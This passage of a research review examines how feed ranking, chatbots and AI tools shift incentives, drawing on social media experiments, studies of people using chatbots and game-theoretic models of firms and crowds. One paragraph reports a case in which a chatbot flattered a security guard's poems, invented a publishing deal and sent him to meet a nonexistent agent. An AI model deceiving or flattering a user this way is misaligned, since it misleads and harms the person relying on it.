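In a 2021 study of Twitter, William Brady and colleagues measured how likes and retweets affected expressions of moral outrage. They used software to detect outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users whose outraged tweets had received more likes and retweets were more likely to express outrage later. Two experiments with 240 people, in which the researchers controlled the feedback, supported the same conclusion. People also adjusted to those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes had less effect on whether someone expressed it.

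*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports that models psychologists developed to explain how animals learn from rewards also fitted people's posting in four large datasets. In an experiment, changing the rate of likes changed how soon people posted again. Survey evidence about the effects of social media is weaker. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* links using Twitter to a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in reported outrage, but people may also open Twitter because they are already angry.

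A like is a small incentive, and its value to the person posting depends on what other people do. Brady's finding about extreme networks is weak evidence that the effects of such incentives add up across a network, because once enough members express outrage, newcomers may copy it without being rewarded with likes. But such networks may also attract people who were already angry.

### What the ranking selects

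How many likes a post can earn depends on how many people see it, which the ranking software largely determines. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets the software would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

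The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17). Overall, readers wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the latest ones, but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the software was evidently better at holding their attention than at finding the political posts they said they wanted.

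Comparing ranked tweets with the latest ones from followed accounts separates the effect of ranking from the effect of people's own choice of accounts, although past rankings probably influenced that choice. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions immediately after each tweet, so their results don't show whether the bad feelings lasted.

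### The 2020 election experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a set of longer experiments around the 2020 American election. The academics had final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. But according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the Facebook invitation agreed to take part, so participants may have differed from other users.

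In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top, for three months from 24 September 2020. In another experiment, some Facebook users stopped seeing reshared posts. About 23,000 people took part in that experiment, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). The table gives the Facebook results from the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, except for the time spent without reshares, which comes from Iyer. Time spent is relative to the average monthly user, and the control group spent 73% more time than that.

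| Change to the feed | What people saw | Time spent | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, 15% more political content, 43% less uncivil content | 37% above average | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts | Less than half as much political news, 31% less content from untrustworthy sources | 64% above average | No significant change in polarisation, but less knowledge of the news |

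People with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on Facebook than the control group, while those whose feeds had no reshares spent about 5% less. The chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources because Meta normally ranks sources that repeatedly share misinformation lower, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains.

A third team reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in eight attitudes. In the project's latest experiment, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*) cut what people saw from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on their beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

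### A control group that changed

These comparisons use the ordinary feed as a baseline, so changes to that feed affect what the results show. Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which altered the control group's feed during the experiment. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over the period.

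Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 posts for every 100. If the emergency changes removed 24% of what the ranked feed would otherwise have shown, the figure without them would have been about 78. Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but only by about half as much. This correction is rough because the changes began about six weeks into the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

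The criticism applies more to the finding on exposure than to the finding on attitudes. The emergency changes widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the chronological and ranked feeds, and attitudes still did not differ. The problem is more serious for Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, because Meta had already cleaned up the feed and left less for them to remove.

In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the information scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu notes that the three-month Meta-backed experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The experimenters also counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice. For Covid vaccines, researchers estimated that misleading posts nobody had flagged had 46 times the total impact of those the fact-checkers caught. The experiment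 is therefore good evidence that removing repeatedly flagged sources for three months changes few minds, but much weaker evidence that misinformation is harmless.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Most people in the Meta experiments had used ranked feeds for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could also test the switch from a chronological feed to a ranked one, because X let users choose between the two. In the summer of 2023, without X's help, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

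Posts by news organisations were 58% less likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts by political activists were 27% more likely. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely.

Switching X's ranking on made people 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on using the platform. Switching it off slightly reduced an index of engagement, but the change was not statistically significant.

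People who switched to the ranked feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalty and their feelings about the two parties did not change. People who switched the ranking off did not change significantly on any of these measures.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by noting that, while the ranking was on, people began following conservative activists it had shown them, and these accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks, those feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People still follow these accounts after the ranking is turned off, which would also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they removed it.

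The asymmetry might have another cause, since people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. Compliance was also mostly self-reported, and X's feed ranking in 2023 may not resemble Facebook's in 2020 or X's today.

### Why opinions moved less than feeds

In most of these experiments, large changes in the posts people saw barely changed their opinions. Even on X, the share of conservative posts in people's feeds rose by 0.35 standard deviations and their attitudes shifted by about a third as much, although the two scales measure different things.

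A large change to a social media feed can make little difference to what someone learns about politics. Suppose a Facebook user sees 250 posts a day, of which 13.5%, or 34, are political. A chronological feed raises that share to about 15.5%. But if she also spends 21% less time on the site and so sees only 198 posts, about 31 of them are political, slightly fewer than before. And she still learns about politics from television and her family.

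Many people also have firm political views already. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on several of the Meta studies, said in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that most people take little interest in politics, and that those who see a lot of unreliable content may seek it out because it suits their beliefs. This explanation fits party loyalty better than it fits opinions about a recent event. On X, attitudes toward the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump shifted, while party loyalty stayed the same.

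Three months may also be too short, or come too late for people whose views had already adapted to the platform. Some evidence for this comes from a 2018 experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Researchers have also changed people's affective polarisation, meaning their dislike of the other party, by moving hostile posts up or down in X's ranked feed.

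### The incentives that stayed the same

Even a long experiment of this kind would miss effects that occur because people change what they post. About 23,000 people took part in the Facebook reshares experiment, when 231 million American adults had accounts. If a senator had 500,000 Facebook followers, about 50 of them would have been in the experiment. If angry posts brought her more attention than calm ones in September, they still did in December, so the experiment gave her no reason to change how she wrote.

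As a result, the chronological feeds contained posts that people had written for a ranked platform. Milli and colleagues likewise note that these experiments leave out general-equilibrium effects. Munger, a political scientist, goes further and says that even an experiment this large could not manipulate the platform's history or its effects on content producers.

Suppose 30% of the political posts in a ranked feed are angry. Researchers switch a few thousand people to a chronological feed, where the figure is 24%, and conclude that ranking adds 6 percentage points. Then the company drops ranking for everyone. Over the next year, politicians notice that angry posts no longer reach more people than calm ones and write fewer of them, and the angry share of political posts in the feed falls to 15%. The full effect of ranking was 15 points, and the experiment detected less than half of it.

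The effect that these experiments miss could also run in the opposite direction. A chronological feed favours whoever posted last, so politicians might respond by posting forty times a day. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* notes that such a feed does not penalise people who post constantly to get attention. Experiments on individual users can't show which response would dominate.

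By Gauthier and colleagues' figures, posts by news organisations are 58% less likely to appear in a ranked feed, which three quarters of users have. If so, a newspaper gains much less from employing someone to write for X than it would if everyone used the chronological feed. But the researchers did not follow newspapers, so they can't say whether any cut back on this work.

The studies of Twitter and X suggest how the incentives might work. The ranking software shows people angrier posts, likes teach users to express more outrage, and users keep following accounts they discovered through the ranking. But each finding comes from a separate study of different people, and no study followed the whole sequence. Users may also dislike the outcome and stay only because everyone else does, but testing that would require data on whole populations.

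### What carries over to AI

Feed ranking uses machine learning, so the findings apply fairly directly to other software that chooses what people see, such as a news app's recommendation system. They apply less directly to chatbots and AI agents.

The lesson about incentives applies well to AI. Suppose a search engine tests AI summaries on 1% of its users, who then click through to news sites half as often. The sites lose about 0.5% of their visitors from search and keep publishing as before. If the company gives everyone the summaries, the sites lose half of those visitors, and some may stop writing the articles that the summaries draw on. The test correctly measured what readers did, but not how the sites would respond to a full launch, because publishing was still profitable during the test.

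Researchers studying AI should also expect the problem that Bagchi and colleagues found. Providers can update a model unannounced in the middle of a study, so that a comparison between people with and without the model mixes two versions of it. The asymmetry on X suggests that researchers should study the effects of introducing a tool and withdrawing it separately. A firm that switches off an AI assistant after two years won't automatically recover the staff or habits it had before.

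Other parts of the social media precedent do not apply to chatbots. Most conversations with a chatbot have no audience, so nobody gives the user likes for being angry, and strangers can't search or copy what she wrote. Where companies train a chatbot on users' ratings, approval changes the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user's. A feed selects among posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot composes a reply to one person. The weak effects of feeds on opinion are therefore no guide to what a persuasive chatbot can do. Hackenburg and colleagues found much larger immediate effects, which suggests that the two differ, although those effects faded with time.

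The evidence from social media also mostly concerns political opinions. Whether a feed changes someone's view of the Ukraine war has little bearing on whether an AI tool changes how many translators an agency employs. Researchers can measure the effect of a feed's ranking by comparing it with the same posts sorted by time. A chatbot's answer has no unranked version, so they have to compare it with what the person would have done otherwise, such as asking a colleague, searching the web or giving up.

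## Studies of people using generative AI

Designers choose how a chatbot behaves, for example whether it waits for a question or asks one, so researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of the same chatbot and compare the results. Several broader recent theories about how widespread use of such tools affects skills, ambitions and business pitches rest mostly on argument and examples.

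### Who asks the questions

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing*, compared two chatbots in a study of 79 medical and nursing students and recent graduates. Each participant studied three charts of a nursing team's work in a simulated ward, then used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write about 150 words on the team's performance. Afterwards, they wrote a second piece, about a different simulation, with no help.

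Both versions of the chatbot used the same model and had the same background information about the charts. They differed in who took the initiative:

| | Reactive chatbot (39 people) | Proactive chatbot (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a reply | The student sends a message | The student opens a chart or answers a question |
| Who chooses the questions | The student | Experts, who wrote a fixed sequence of six |
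| What happens after a reply | The chatbot waits | The chatbot asks the next question |
| Who decides when to change charts | The student | The chatbot suggests it when the questions run out |

Two coders labelled all 554 messages, for example as stating a fact from a chart or as applying a general idea correctly. Software recorded which labels tended to occur close together and gave each conversation a position on a scale. Jin and colleagues measured the gap between the groups with Cliff's delta:

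δ = P(a member of group A scores higher) − P(a member of group B scores higher)

The gap between the groups was 0.56 for reasoning alone and 0.78 when the measure also included how actively students took part. If there are no ties, a random member of one group would outscore a random member of the other in 78% and 89% of pairs, respectively. In the proactive conversations, observations about the charts were more closely tied to correct interpretations. The reactive conversations contained more requests for facts.

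These figures probably exaggerate how differently the students were thinking. The chatbots wrote 310 of the 554 messages, so part of the gap reflects the proactive chatbot's script. The software also selected the scale that best separated the two groups, which would produce some separation even if the chatbots had been identical. Many students with the proactive chatbot probably didn't answer all six of its questions. If all 40 had, they would have sent 240 of the students' 244 messages, leaving four for the reactive group.

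The second piece of writing is a better test of the students' own ability, and the type of chatbot made no significant difference to it. There could still be an effect, because a plain comparison of groups this small has only about a 59% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The analysis also controlled for each student's mark on the first piece, which would have hidden part of the benefit if the proactive chatbot had taught students something that improved both pieces. Since everyone had a chatbot for the first piece, the experiment can't show whether AI help left students better or worse at writing alone.

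### The feature, the user and the task

Jin and colleagues also tested each student's knowledge of generative AI with 20 multiple-choice questions. They expected this knowledge to matter more with the reactive chatbot, whose users have to know what to ask. They use the term "agency gap" for a mismatch between the initiative a system requires and the initiative its user can exercise.

Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had 11–15% greater odds of a better rating for using the charts, for critical thinking and for the second piece overall. This is a small effect. Odds 14% greater would raise a 50% chance of a better rating to 53%. Knowledge of AI did not predict how insightful, well organised or well written the piece was.

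Jin and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and found that knowledge of AI predicted performance on the second piece only among people who had used the reactive chatbot. This pattern is consistent with the agency gap, but a formal test found no significant difference between the groups, so they treat the idea as a hypothesis for larger studies.

Participants' written comments afterwards suggest the task mattered too, since a design that helps with a difficult chart can get in the way on an easy one. One person who used the reactive chatbot found it slower than reading the graphs. Another, who used the proactive version, said that on the first question it had only confirmed what the chart plainly showed. Fourteen others said the proactive chatbot helped them combine the charts into one interpretation, the harder part of the exercise.

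Participants earned £8 for about an hour's work. Nobody graded them, and no employer or teacher had a stake in the results. If a hospital bought the proactive chatbot and required its nurses to answer all six questions before filing a report, the chatbot's requests would become demands, in Davis's terms. Nurses would answer more of the questions than the participants did, and a researcher who looked only at the hospital's chat records might attribute the difference to the chatbot's design rather than the manager's rule.

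### Practice and dependence

"Proactive" can describe two designs with nearly opposite effects on how much the user does. The chatbot in the experiment asked questions and left students to work out the answers. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) considers assistants that anticipate what someone would do and do it for her. For example, an assistant might use her email, calendar and location to work out when she has to leave for a meeting. This spares her several distracting steps, but she also takes less part in connecting her digital tools with the rest of her life. The paper leaves open how this affects people over time.

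In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (*AI & Society*), Ferdman (2025) argues that AI can weaken core human capacities, such as the capacities to think, form relationships, create and make an effort. Ferdman is not worried about the loss of particular skills such as basket-weaving, which people have always given up as technology changed. In Ferdman's view, people develop the core capacities as they develop skills, through long practice alongside others who have mastered and value them. A skilled person also decides when to start, whereas a habit is a response to a trigger.

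An environment is "capacity-hostile" if it offers few occasions for this kind of practice and discourages people from finding others. A "capacity-conducive" environment, such as a good public library, encourages it. Ferdman's main example of a possibly hostile environment is the AI personal assistant. Sunsama, a scheduling app, lists the user's tasks each morning, prompts her to rank them, fits them into her calendar and tells her when to take a break. Ferdman thinks such tools invite people to follow plans instead of making them.

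Ferdman accepts that handing tasks to a machine is often harmless. Washing machines removed drudgery, and someone who lets an assistant arrange her diary may use the time to exercise her capacities elsewhere. The danger comes when assistants take over so many activities at once that she has no obvious other way to exercise those capacities.

The label "capacity-hostile" can't by itself explain a loss of skill, because Ferdman defines the term partly by that effect. The explanation has to come from the features Ferdman proposes to examine: how many activities a tool leaves to its users, how much they do in person, and how much they do with other people. Researchers could measure these before anyone's skills had changed.

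Whether the loss matters depends partly on whether planning is valued only for its results. Suppose a ward manager takes 40 minutes a week to draw up the shifts, and an assistant cuts this to five. After a year, doing it by hand takes her 60 minutes. If the assistant fails in two weeks of the year, she saves 35 minutes in each of the other 50 and loses 20 in each of those two, so she is more than 28 hours ahead. But the assistant may fail when half the staff are ill, and she will be out of practice when the job is hardest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem with automation in 1983. Ferdman's objection would apply even if the assistant never failed, because it rests on the view that exercising judgement is valuable in itself.

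The structural part of Ferdman's argument concerns learning from others. If the ward manager no longer draws up shifts by hand, a trainee who prefers to do without the assistant has nobody to show her how, and others may stop seeing the point of learning. This is a spillover because the trainee is affected by a tool she doesn't use.

Ferdman cites a 2023 study in which reliance on automation eroded workers' awareness of what they were doing, their competence and their ability to check the output. The study is too early to cover people who have worked with chatbots for years. Jin and colleagues tested writing straight after one short session, so their results also provide little evidence about long-term use.

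A trial of dependence would have to give some people an assistant for months, withhold it from others, and then test both groups without it. It would also have to distinguish people who can't do without the assistant from people who don't want to. A ward manager working without it might draw up shifts as well as ever but resent having to, while another might happily go back to pen and paper and make more mistakes.

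Records of what people ask chatbots can't replace such a trial. Ferdman cites a 2025 ranking of uses in which "organizing my life" came second and "finding purpose" third. The ranking suggests many people bring large questions to chatbots. But a user's request for help planning her day looks the same in the records whether she used to plan well or never planned at all.

### Imagining a future

Asking a chatbot for help finding a purpose may also change which futures a person considers. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, use the term "aspirational affordance" for the way images, stories and concepts make some possibilities easier to imagine than others. A film about a woman who runs a company can make that career seem attainable to a girl watching it, while many films in which only men run companies can make it seem less so.

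An image does not automatically influence the people who see it. Fazelpour and Magnani distinguish between what an image makes possible, whether someone notices the possibility, and whether she acts on it. A college advertisement may promise a fulfilling career, but a reader's schooling, money and family support affect whether she applies. The two therefore criticise testing models by counting stereotypes in their output without considering who will see it. They cite research finding that the statistical balance of such portrayals does not reliably predict what people come to believe.

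They define an aspirational harm as a loss or distortion of the ideas people need to imagine possible lives. For example, a careers chatbot might try to encourage girls into engineering by describing successful women, but always choose women who proved tougher than the men around them. The chatbot has not demeaned women or denied anyone a job, but a girl who doesn't see herself as tough may conclude that engineering is not for her.

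After the protests in Iran against compulsory hijab, Fazelpour and Magnani asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E for pictures of Iranian girls outside their school in 2040. The pictures added drones and holographic tablets but showed none of the political change the protesters wanted. The researchers describe the test as informal, and by their own argument it is also incomplete because it examines only the output. To find out whether such pictures narrow people's imagination, a researcher would have to show different sets to Iranian schoolgirls and ask what futures they could imagine for themselves.

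*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) retells the case of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time and discussed them with a chatbot for months. The chatbot praised the poems, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a meeting with an agent who did not exist. He later printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. In Gaver's terms, publication was a false affordance, and the guard discovered this only after he had come to count on it.

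Ji's other example is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs she hopes to get. This example doesn't depend on the software making anything up, and her choice may have been sensible given what anyone could have told her at the time.

Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons for thinking that AI's influence on aspirations differs from that of films or books. Conversations with a chatbot are personal and private, so nobody else can dispute what it suggests. AI tools also affect the people who write films, advertisements and books. Finally, a few companies supply most of the systems. This third reason is the most relevant to incentives. A careers adviser who overrates a profession misleads pupils at one school, and an adviser at another may underrate it. If most pupils ask the same chatbot, its mistakes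 don't cancel out, and too many pupils may train for the same jobs.

### When both sides use AI

The effect of a chatbot on someone's prospects can also depend on whether the people judging her use one. Nyilasy (2026), in *Ghost Framing Theory*, considers founders who use generative AI to pitch their companies to investors, and investors who use it to assess the pitches. He lists five "rhetorical affordances" that serve both sides:

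- *Generativeness* is the ability to produce text from almost nothing.
- *Extreme combinatorics* is the ability to combine many documents and demands into one account.
- *Tone repertoire* is the ability to write in the style of different groups.
- *Velocity/energy* is the ability to work fast without tiring.
- *Shared substratum* is access to the mass of human writing on which the model was trained.

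Several of these are closer to software features than to actions. "Shared substratum" would fail the test that Evans and colleagues proposed, while "a founder with no financial training can write a plausible revenue forecast" would pass.

Nyilasy also calls these affordances transitive, meaning that they enable a third party as well as the user. When AI helps a founder explain her company clearly, for example, an investor can understand it more easily. But this benefit follows from how the founder chose to use the software, and other effects of her choice are less welcome. Nyilasy himself mentions that a polished pitch may be a weaker sign of a company's quality once every founder can produce one.

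Suppose an investor receives 100 pitches, 20 of them from strong companies. Before AI, 16 of the strong companies and 20 of the weak ones sent polished documents, so 44% of the polished pitches came from strong companies. Once all 100 are polished, the figure is 20%, and the investor can no longer use polish to identify strong companies. A founder who used AI early had an advantage, but now she needs it just to avoid looking careless.

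Nyilasy makes three predictions about companies of equal quality, which he offers as theory without reporting a test. Founders who use AI will appeal more to investors at first. The advantage will be greater when investors use AI too, and founders who don't use it will be more likely to be rejected. These effects will fade as founder and investor get to know each other. If the second prediction is right, each side's use of AI increases the pressure on the other, a change in incentives of the kind described in accounts of structural risk.

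His opening case is weak evidence for secrecy, although the "ghost" in the theory's name refers to hidden use. The co-founder of a coffee company used ChatGPT to write his whole application to a pitch competition, said so openly, and won, though nobody knows whether he would have won without it.

An experiment could give investors pitches for the same companies, some written with AI and some without, and let half of the investors use AI to assess them. That would test the second prediction but, like the experiments on social media feeds, it would not show what happens after everyone has started using AI.

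### Better stories, more alike

In an early experiment reported in 2024, the economists Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that stories written with the help of AI-generated ideas were individually better but more similar to one another. Fazelpour and Magnani cite other work in which AI widened the range of ideas available to one professional but narrowed the range across a group. They add that the narrowing may be stronger for cultures and groups that are already less advantaged.

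A tendency towards sameness can limit itself or grow, depending on how readers respond. Suppose ten writers contribute to a magazine. Readers give 6 out of 10 to a story built on the writer's own idea. They give 7 to a story built on an AI idea, minus 0.2 for every such story in the issue, because these stories start to feel familiar. If all ten writers use AI, each story scores 5, so a writer would do better with her own idea. Writers have a reason to switch back until only five use AI, when both kinds of story score 6.

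But if the editor chooses stories using an AI that favours writing like its own, the writers who went back to their own ideas will get more rejections. Writers gain nothing by being different in that case, even if readers would have preferred their stories. Experiments in which people rate single stories can't distinguish these two situations, because the raters don't choose what to publish and the writers never learn how readers reacted.

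### How quickly findings age

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o in their experiment, and OpenAI has since released several generations of more capable models. Experts wrote the proactive chatbot's questions, so a newer model could ask the same ones in the same order. It would probably give better comments on the students' answers, and students might learn more from them. Whether students learn more by answering questions than by asking them may depend less on the model, but the experiment would have to be repeated to find out.

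The questions about AI that Jin and colleagues used are also becoming outdated. One is whether a language model is unlikely to give an accurate summary of the latest financial trends. The intended answer appears to be yes, because the model has no information from after its training, but that is wrong for a chatbot that can search the web. A student who understands current chatbots could therefore score lower than one who remembers how older ones worked, which would make knowledge of AI seem less useful than it is.

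Fazelpour and Magnani's pictures came from one image generator, and an update could change them without weakening the general argument. Nyilasy's theory itself depends on what the technology can do. He assumes that AI assists founders and does not replace them, since it produces nothing useful without a person to prompt it, and he calls fully autonomous agents science fiction. Software agents already carry out long tasks with little supervision. If founders and investors leave most of the work to them, his second prediction might still hold, but his third, which relies on founder and investor getting to know each other, would be harder to defend.

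None of these studies repeated its test on a later model, so they can't show which findings would last. The easiest check would be to run the same experiment on an old and a new model at the same time, with the same tasks and the same kind of participants. If the original result appeared with the old model but not the new one, the difference would be due to the model. If it appeared with neither, the original finding might have been a fluke, or people might have changed how they use chatbots since.

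## Formal models: from individual choices to changed incentives

Experiments on people using chatbots can show how each person responds, but not what happens to a trade once everyone has responded. Researchers can study that collective effect with a formal model, in which they write down what each actor gains from each choice and calculate the result.

### Two firms and a safety test

Suppose two software firms share a market and each earns £10 million a year. Both test every release for safety. A firm that skips the tests gets its releases out sooner and takes an amount s from the earnings of a careful rival. It also risks an accident, at an expected cost to the firm of 4. If both firms skip, neither gets ahead, and each bears the 4. A firm's yearly earnings are then:

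| Firm's choice | If the rival tests | If the rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 10 | 10 − s |
| Skip | 10 + s − 4 | 10 − 4 |

At first, writing a release takes ten months and testing it takes two. Skipping the tests cuts the total from twelve months to ten, and s is 3. Against a rival that tests, a firm earns 10 if it tests and 9 if it skips. Against a rival that skips, it earns 7 if it tests and 6 if it skips. Testing earns more either way, so both firms test and earn 10.

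Then an AI coding tool cuts the writing to two months, while testing still takes two. Skipping the tests now gets a release out in half the time, and s rises to 6. Against a rival that tests, a firm earns 12 by skipping and 10 by testing. Against a rival that skips, it earns 6 by skipping and 4 by testing. Both firms therefore skip, and each earns 6.

Skipping beats testing against a rival that tests when 10 + s − 4 > 10, and against a rival that skips when 10 − 4 > 10 − s. Both conditions reduce to s > 4. An AI tool that raised s from 1 to 3.9 would leave both firms testing, but a further small improvement that pushed s above 4 would make both stop. Several years without a visible effect on safety would therefore be poor evidence that the next improvement is harmless.

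The tool worked as its makers intended. Both firms could always have skipped, but the tool changed the payoff from skipping.

### What a trial in one firm would record

Suppose one firm skips testing for a year as a trial while its rival keeps testing. Its earnings rise from 10 to 12, and its analysts report a gain of 2. If both firms skip testing, each earns 4 less than when both tested. In this example of the aggregation gap, the trial correctly measures what a firm gains by skipping alone, but the effect on the whole market has the opposite sign.

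A researcher who used the rival as a control group would make a larger error. The trial lowers the rival's payoff by 6, so she would compare 12 with 4 and report a gain of 8. Spillovers exaggerate the benefit of skipping here, whereas in the accounting office they made the phones look less important than they were.

Once both firms have stopped testing, a firm that resumes testing alone earns 4 while its rival earns 12. Its testing may not make the public much safer either, because many of its customers will have moved to the firm that doesn't test.

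Small changes to the assumptions change the outcome. The 4 covers only what an accident costs the firm. If customers and bystanders bore half of that cost, skipping tests would pay at any s above 2. Buyers of cars and baby products often pay extra for safety, and in such a market a firm that skipped tests might lose customers, which would make s negative. The game also assumes that the size of the market is fixed. If faster releases brought each firm another 5 from new customers, both would earn 11 without tests. Neither firm would then be worse off than if both had tested, though people hurt in accidents might be.

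The game also has the firms choose only once, while real firms compete year after year. Suppose each keeps testing for as long as the other does. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year, because its rival stops testing too. If money a year from now is worth a fraction d of the same money today, the later losses add up to 4d / (1 − d), which is more than the gain of 2 when d is above one third. Few firms discount the future heavily enough for d to be lower than that, so two firms that can see each other's tests could probably both keep testing. This is harder with forty firms or when outsiders can't tell who has tested, and hardest when the winner of this year's race may drive its rival out of the market.

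### Waiting for others to go first

A firm in this game gains s − 4 by skipping, whatever its rival does. The more reluctant accountants, by contrast, had no reason to answer evening email until enough colleagues did. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out what happens in such cases in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her.

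Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before he joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. Now replace the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2. The instigator still breaks his window, but everyone else needs at least two rioters before joining, so the riot ends with him. The two crowds differ by a single person, but newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them.

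The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less. The process stops when F(r) = r, which in the altered crowd happens at 1%. Bell-shaped distributions can be just as sensitive. With an average threshold of 25, the number of rioters stays at about six or fewer until the standard deviation reaches roughly 12.2, and then jumps to nearly 100.

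The same arithmetic applies to firms. Suppose 100 insurers are deciding whether to let software settle claims without a human check, and their thresholds match those of the altered crowd. One insurer delegates and 99 hold back. Then an update makes the software slightly cheaper, and every threshold falls by one. The two insurers that were waiting for two competitors to delegate now wait for only one, and all 100 end up delegating. If a researcher had first given the update to one insurer chosen at random, she would have had a 98% chance of seeing no change, because only those two would have responded.

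Real managers are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed trigger with a probability of joining:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already taking part, and m sets how sharply she responds. With m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter among 100 people joins with a probability of 45%, so the riot can now spread even if nobody has a threshold of 1. Macy and Evtushenko also let rioters drop out.

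The simulated crowds were at Granovetter's critical point, with thresholds that followed a bell curve. When people joined exactly at their thresholds, a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With a little randomness, every riot came to include everyone, mostly within 25 steps. Randomness made outcomes only modestly more predictable when thresholds were evenly spread, as in the story of the missing rioter, and groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

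Macy and Evtushenko still accept Granovetter's main point, that a group's behaviour can't be inferred from its members' preferences. Their correction isn't reassuring about AI, because in their simulations with bell-shaped threshold distributions, randomness set off some cascades that would otherwise have failed and never stopped one that would otherwise have succeeded. In a trade with a thousand firms, a few managers who delegate to AI on impulse might be enough to start the rest, while in a trade with only ten, the outcome may depend on which firms they are.

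Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter reports a test by David Dozier, who had records of when each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how thresholds depended on women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of ordinary methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more than half. However, some of the characteristics could not have been measured before adoption began.

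We also can't tell from a list of thresholds whether the outcome suits anyone. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to commit crimes but would have lost status by refusing. Similarly, every insurer may delegate while wishing that none had.

### Hospital beds

Ercole (2026), in *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI*, uses a game-theoretic model to explain why AI tools that save time on particular tasks have changed hospitals so little. A ward with a free bed can report it or hold it back. Reporting it helps patients move through the hospital but brings the ward another admission, with more work and risk. If the other wards hold back their beds, one ward's report does little to move patients through, so each ward does best by holding back too.

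Ercole distinguishes three kinds of AI by how they affect this choice. The costs below are invented and leave out the small benefit from better flow.

| Kind of AI | Example | Cost to the ward of reporting | Cost of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 | 2 | Hold back |
| Lowers effort | Drafts discharge summaries | 5 | 1 | Hold back |
| Improves visibility | Forecasts discharges, so managers spot half the hidden beds and impose a penalty of 6 | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Hold back |
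| Changes who bears the risk | Sends extra staff as soon as a ward reports a bed | 1.5 | 2 | Report |

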